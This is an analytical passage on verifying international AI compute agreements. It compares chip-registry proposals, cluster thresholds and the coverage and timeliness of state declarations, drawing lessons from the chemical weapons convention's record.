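*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, compares ways to check many possible agreements. It describes a registry that lists a unique identifier for each AI chip, its current owner and possibly its location. In one version, every state takes responsibility for all the chips within its borders and keeps demonstrating this to the other states. An earlier design, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), would also require governments to declare the machines that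 manufacture the chips.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing AI agreements by controlling hardware. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only four set any thresholds. Three of those four give a size for chip clusters: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts these sizes to H100s and adds the two rules that governments have written.

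| Proposal or rule | Threshold | Roughly, in H100s | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | the government registers the cluster |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10¹⁷ operations per second | 100 | the cluster needs a licence |
| EU data center rules | 500 kW | 500 | the operator reports |
| Aguirre | 10¹⁸ operations per second | 1,000 | the cluster needs a licence |
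| US rule proposed in 2024 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 | the company reports |

The lowest threshold is about 6,000 times smaller than the highest, and the choice between them determines how many sites an official has to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 MW, enough for about 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW, enough for about 100 H100s. Many of these may hold no AI chips, but someone would have to ask to find out. By comparison, the OPCW's whole list of declared chemical facilities has about 5,500 entries.

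### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15%, which leaves about 10% for all other countries. The dataset has gaps. China's share rose from about 20% in 2019 to about 40% in early 2022 and then fell, and the researchers were not sure whether the rise was real. The figures are also eighteen months old, which is a long time in this industry.

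Outsiders can identify the owners of most leading AI chips but the locations of far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten report figures from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch's list of large data centers accounts for only 15% of the chips, although Epoch was not trying to find smaller sites.

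Private owners hold about 85% of AI supercomputer capacity, according to the figures in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. A government would therefore have to question companies to compile its declaration, and that step took the United States a long time with chemicals.

### Compute-weighted coverage

Compute-weighted coverage is the share of the world's AI computing power that states have declared. If *s* is a state's share of the total and *c* is the fraction of its computing power that it declares (zero if it files nothing), coverage is the sum of *s* × *c* over all states.

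The shares in this example are invented. Of 193 states, State A has 70% of the computing power and State B has 15%. Fifteen mid-sized hosts split 14% equally, 60 minor hosts have 1% between them, and the other 116 states have almost none.

| What goes wrong | States that filed | Computing power covered |
|---|---|---|
| State A sends nothing | 99% | 30% |
| State A files but leaves out a third of its chips | 100% | 77% |
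| Five of the mid-sized hosts send nothing | 97% | 95% |
| All 60 minor hosts send nothing | 69% | 99% |
| All 60 minor hosts and the 116 states with no chips send nothing | 9% | 99% |

A filing rate of 9% can therefore be a much better result than one of 99%. An incomplete declaration from State A would also reduce coverage by 23 points, compared with 15 if every mid-sized and minor host filed nothing. The American delay in filing chemical declarations was a milder case of the same problem.

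To calculate the share of chips that states had declared, the treaty body would need a total that did not come from the declarations. Otherwise the figure would have the same flaw as the OPCW's 99.5% for chemical production sites, and would be just as high if half the chips were undeclared.

Undeclared chips could also be dangerous even when coverage is high. If each of the 20.2 million chips counted as one H100, a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be only 0.5% of the total. By Scher and colleagues' calculations, that cluster could finish a training run of the banned size in under three hours. Coverage is useful for deciding which governments to chase for a declaration, but it is a poor measure of whether anyone is breaking the rules.

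### Predictions by type of state

| Type of state | Prediction | Finding behind it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | first declaration more than a year late if the government has no law or order in force to collect the data | first industrial chemical declaration almost three years late, half of that time in Congress | moderate |
| Both main holders | punctual once a working system exists | of 41 governments with Schedule 2 or 3 forecasts to make, four filed their 2024 figures late, none by more than 16 days | moderate |
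| Both main holders | some military or intelligence sites left out | Syria's false declaration, the only clear case of large-scale concealment among the countries examined | low |
| Mid-sized hosts | first lists miss a large part of the sites | operators of about a third of the EU's estimated data centers had reported nine months after the deadline | high |
| Mid-sized hosts | much fuller lists within about five years of a law that compels companies to answer | India's count of other chemical production facilities rose by 48% between 2007 and 2010 | low |
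| States with almost nothing | many never file, or file once and stop | 92 of 193 parties sent no annual chemical declaration for 2024; eight UN members have never reported under Resolution 1540 | high |

The United States and China hold about 90% of AI computing power, so the share that gets declared depends mostly on those two governments. Averages over 193 states are of little use for predicting it. The prediction for the United States may be too pessimistic, because in 2024 the Commerce Department proposed compute reports under an existing law. But the episode also suggests that a president who disliked the reporting duty could end it within a day. The chemical record is less useful for predicting what China will do. China filed its 2024 chemical figures between 12 and 21 March 2025, before the deadline, which suggests that it could count civilian data centers if it wanted to.

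The prediction for mid-sized hosts is firmer because the European evidence is about data centers and comes from governments with money and staff. The evidence is still imperfect because the EU asked about energy, not chips. An office asking only about AI chips would have fewer companies to approach, but some would be the cloud companies that refused to answer in Europe.

Punctuality with chemical declarations might be a quick way to gauge whether mid-sized data center hosts would file compute declarations on time. Ireland, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, all established data center locations, are not on the OPCW's list of governments that had filed their 2025 figures by 31 March 2026. Denmark and Indonesia are also missing. Japan, India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom are on the list.

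This is very weak evidence of how any of them would handle a compute declaration. Ireland had been only two days late the year before, and Singapore four. The Emirates had filed on time in 2025. Singapore sent its forecasts for 2026 more than a month before the main deadline for Schedule 2 plants, so its office can evidently meet a deadline. A different ministry would probably handle a compute declaration anyway, and it would be asking different companies for information. For Ireland, the 15% response rate in the first EU data center round is a much more relevant warning.

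Governments would miss more deadlines if they had to file more often. Of those with chemical activities to declare for 2024, 77% filed on time. Updates every 90 days would mean about four deadlines a year, and if lateness were random, only about 35% of governments would meet all four. The same governments tend to be late repeatedly, so the real figure would be between 35% and 77%.

### The cost of a late declaration

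A list of chemical plants stays useful for years. India's count of other chemical production facilities grew by only 3% between 2010 and 2017, so a three-year-old list would still have been nearly right. Computing power changes much faster. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew about 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025.

| Delay | Growth of the leading supercomputer in the meantime |
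|---|---|
| 90 days | 1.25 times |
| 1 year | 2.5 times |
| 18 months | 4 times |
| 3 years | 16 times |

If a compute declaration were as late as the first American chemical one, the leading machine it described would have about 6% of the performance of the machine that had since taken its place. Kuwait sent its 2024 chemical figures 364 days late, and they probably lost little usefulness, but a list of AI clusters delivered that late would be badly out of date.

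Annual declarations would be out of date even if governments filed them on time. If governments had 90 days after the end of the year to report, as they do for chemicals, the figures would be three months old when they arrived and fifteen months old when the next set replaced them. At the same growth rate, the leading machine would be about three times as powerful by then. This is a good reason for the 90-day update that Scher and colleagues want, even though more governments would miss it.

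The growth rate is for the largest machines, not any country's total, and it may not continue. Slower growth would weaken the argument but would reverse it only if AI hardware came to change as slowly as chemical plants do.

### Thresholds that have to change

Five years after the 2020 additions to Schedule 1 took effect, the OPCW knew of only 82 parties that had applied them domestically. Compute thresholds would need revising far more often than the chemical schedules. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that the thresholds will have to fall, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Harack and colleagues point out that thresholds might also need to rise, if further research shows that only much larger models are dangerous. They recommend that any rules include a way to revise thresholds quickly.

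Scher and colleagues propose letting the head of the treaty body change an international threshold immediately in an emergency. The change would last thirty days, after which it would need the approval of an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. This is faster than the chemical convention's 180 days, but the convention's main delay came afterwards, when countries had to change their national laws. Almost no parliament could do that in thirty days.

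Suppose a treaty lowers its threshold every year and a country passes each change into law five years late. Companies between the threshold in national law and the treaty's lower one would not have to report their chips to their government, even though the government would have to declare those chips to the treaty body. Governments that have not updated their chemical lists may already be in this position.

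The remedy is for national laws to refer to whatever threshold the treaty currently sets, as some countries' chemical laws refer directly to the Convention's schedules. Legislators may dislike this, because it lets an official abroad change what companies at home must report. As a compromise, parliament could let a minister adopt a new threshold by regulation, within limits fixed in advance. The OPCW's seven initial measures already include the power to issue detailed regulations, so the idea is familiar to many governments.

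### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

Compute would be easier to declare than chemicals in some ways, because a leading AI chip depends on very few suppliers. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. Chemicals have no such bottleneck. A treaty body with access to the suppliers' records could estimate how many chips existed before any government filed.

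Taiwan is not a UN member, so the records of the Chemical Weapons Convention and Resolution 1540 contain nothing about how it files. Scher and colleagues suggest an arrangement like the one for nuclear inspections. Taiwan accepts those inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

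Power use also helps reveal data centers, but only large ones. A data center with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on such a small building. With 1,000 chips it can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and with 100 it fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW detection limit from a satellite-image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They concede that this is a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. They also think that a government trying hard to hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips might succeed.

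Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 MW could come from a data center, a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. The United States alone had 137 identified cryptocurrency mining sites, with an estimated total capacity of more than 10,000 MW. An inspector could therefore use power data to choose which sites to visit, but not to tell which ones house AI clusters.

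Rented and foreign-owned capacity makes compute harder to declare. A chemical plant's operator knows what the plant produces, but an AI data center in Malaysia might belong to a local landlord, hold chips owned by an American cloud company and do work for a customer in a third country. If host governments file, they will have to get the figures from landlords who often do not have them, as the EU found. If the owners' governments file, the United States would declare machines in other countries, and the hosts might object. Requiring both to file would let the treaty body compare two figures, but 70% of the larger transfers in the OPCW's trade data had discrepancies, which suggests that many of the compute figures would not match.

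The motives for concealment are a bigger problem. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government with a secret nerve agent factory has already broken the main ban and has no lawful reason to hide the factory. AI computing is lawful, and armies and intelligence agencies want it for secret work. Harack and colleagues assume that they will use it and that an agreement may have to cover those uses. A government could therefore omit a military data center without believing that it was cheating. Harack and colleagues mention that a state might take public responsibility for a chip without revealing exactly where it is, and that vaguer locations could reduce the risk to military sites. Scher and colleagues point to a precedent, the classified agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons in 1991.

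Declaring AI compute would also burden owners more than declaring chemicals does. A declared chemical company may be inspected but goes on making its products. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a declared cluster would be monitored, its owner might have to move it to another building, and large training runs would be illegal. In the terms of Downs and colleagues, this would be a much deeper treaty, so the generally good behaviour of governments that host chemical industries is weak evidence of how governments would behave under it. A simple duty to report, without limits, would be closer to the chemical case, and the predictions above fit it better.

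Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, leaving out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which they say could take effect sooner than the technical limits. The chemical record is mostly about such obstacles. Their scheme also assumes that most existing chips would be declared when the agreement began and that detection would be needed only for the rest. If a main holder's first declaration came years late, detection would also have to cover that holder's existing chips, which it was not designed to do.

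### Remedies

The record most strongly supports passing laws before the agreement takes effect. Scher and colleagues cite the American chemical weapons act of 1998 as a precedent for bringing private companies into line with a treaty, but the act came 18 months after the treaty took effect. The 120 days in their own proposal, counted from the date the treaty took effect, would have run out in August 1997, before the House of Representatives had passed any version of the bill.

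A compute treaty could avoid this by entering into force for a state only once its reporting law was in operation. Because a law can be passed without taking effect immediately, as India's chemical act was, the test would have to be the date from which companies must report. A reluctant government could still stay outside the treaty by never finishing its law. To limit that, the treaty could start for the states with most of the world's computing power at the same time, once they were all ready.

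Governments could prepare for compute declarations without a treaty. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), Scher and Thiergart recommend that large computing providers report the locations of their AI data centers to domestic regulators. They also suggest tax incentives for universities and small firms that move their chips into large data centers, which would leave governments fewer owners to ask. Sweden or Ireland would gain more from a register of data center locations than from a model law, since the hard part in the EU was finding the sites and getting the companies to reply.

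Supplier records are the best available cross-check on declarations. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales data from server builders and from chip makers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei. If these records showed 50,000 chips delivered to a country whose government declared 30,000, the treaty body could ask about the other 20,000. With serial numbers, it could ask about particular chips, which the OPCW cannot do with tonnes of a chemical. Some explanations would be innocent, such as a resale abroad or a shipment still in a warehouse.

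Smuggling would defeat part of this check. Scher and colleagues think that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have probably been smuggled into China, and the sellers' records would place those chips in other countries. The records would also have to come from companies under pressure from their own governments, including Huawei. Sellers' records can reveal an honest undercount like India's more reliably than a state project that bought its chips through intermediaries.

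A compute treaty could require governments with nothing to declare to file a nil declaration, which would take little work. Nobody could then mistake a government's silence for an empty declaration, as can happen with chemicals. Small foreign ministries already complain about the number of reports they owe, so it would be sensible to ask for the form once and let it stand until supplier records showed chips arriving in the country. A government could falsify a nil form as easily as any other, but its false statement would at least be on record.

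Staged deadlines would put the largest clusters first. The main text of Scher and colleagues' draft gives governments 120 days to register everything, but an appendix sets out a more gradual timetable that nearly matches the time each size of cluster would need to complete a banned training run:

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to complete a banned run | Deadline for registration |
|---|---|---|
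| 10,000 | 1.2 days | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | year 2 |

Starting with the largest clusters is sensible. The Commerce Department also dealt with the more sensitive chemical sites first, and most AI chips are in relatively few facilities, so a short list would cover most of the computing power. The deadlines are much less realistic. No government in the chemical record compiled a list of private sites within one day or even ten, and the timetable would work only if, as the draft assumes, intelligence agencies and domestic regulators had already found the large clusters. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that a staged approach gives a state more chances to hide chips in the smaller classes while inspectors are busy with the large ones.

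Help should go first to the hosts whose declarations would add most to coverage. The OPCW gives much of its help to countries without complete laws, many of which have little chemical industry. That is reasonable for a treaty meant to ban chemical weapons in every country. For compute, the same budget would cover more chips if it went to perhaps twenty mid-sized hosts. The OPCW made 65 assistance visits in about two years, so reaching twenty countries is feasible. The visiting teams would need to include people who understand data center leases and electricity connections as well as lawyers, because many of these governments can write their own laws.

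Aiming help in this way would leave the poorest countries until last, and they might reasonably resent a treaty body that asked them for declarations but offered them nothing. It could also fail if companies began to build where reporting was weakest. A country can come to host a data center in much less than the twenty years that some chemical weapons bills have spent as drafts. The treaty body would therefore need to watch chip orders and building permits in countries that had filed nil declarations, and offer help before the first large site opened.
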